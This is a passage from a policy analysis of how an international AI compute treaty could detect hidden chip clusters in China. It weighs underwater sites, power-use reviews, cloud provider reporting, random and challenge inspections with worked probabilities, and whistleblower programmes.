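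The seabed is a less likely hiding place. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that 100,000 H100s would draw about 150 megawatts. They think a state could power and cool them underwater but would struggle with repairs, and that satellites and ship tracking would be most likely to detect the site during construction.

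**Power data** could reveal much smaller sites to Beijing than to anyone else. Chinese planners' energy reviews start at five million kilowatt-hours a year. At 70 per cent use, and ignoring cooling, that is:

5,000,000 ÷ (8,760 hours × 0.7) ≈ 815 kilowatts

A site with just 400 to 450 H100e of Huawei 910Cs would reach that level. Even 1,000 H100e of newer Nvidia chips would slightly exceed it, so the planners should have a record of all hundred sites in the example if the developer built them from scratch. An existing factory might already have enough power, in which case there might be no new review.

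Foreign inspectors would have only the records China chose to share. They would also have trouble telling a data centre from other users with steady electricity demand, such as a paper mill or a chemical plant. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting any site with unusually high consumption, including every aluminium smelter, to make sure nobody has converted it into a data centre.

**Reports by host states and cloud providers** are the main way to find compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. They are likely to work for large providers in countries that have joined the agreement, but not for small ones elsewhere. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would require providers to check who their customers are. MIRI's draft would have each country register the clusters in its jurisdiction, so Malaysia would list the chips in Johor but would not have to name the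 tenant.

Inspections can show whether a suspicious building contains AI chips, but inspectors usually need a reason to go there. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that no country has ever made such a demand. Governments may fear embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, or a similar demand in return.

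Random visits have an interesting effect on scattered sites. Suppose inspectors had a list of 10,000 buildings in China that could hold 1,000 H100e, and visited 500 of them in a year. Each building would have a 5 per cent chance of a visit. If all the hidden sites were on the list, the chance of finding at least one would be:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent with ten hidden sites

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99 per cent with a hundred

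A developer that divides its chips among more sites makes each site harder to see but gives inspectors more chances to find one. Finding one helps only if the threshold is low, because otherwise the small site would be legal. Carrying out 500 inspections a year in one country would also take an enormous effort. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons involved hundreds of inspections over its first few years.

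**Whistleblowers** can report a site of any size, and each extra site means more people know about it. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well whistleblower programmes work, because that depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. The US financial regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, which shows that insiders will report companies if the reward is high and the law protects them.

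That evidence is most relevant to companies hiding chips from Beijing. An engineer on a secret state project in China would risk prison for talking to foreign inspectors, and the engineer's family could suffer too. Scher suggests also offering asylum to relatives, but the engineer would still have to get them out of the country. Rating whistleblowers "very useful" therefore seems too generous if the Chinese government itself is hiding the chips.
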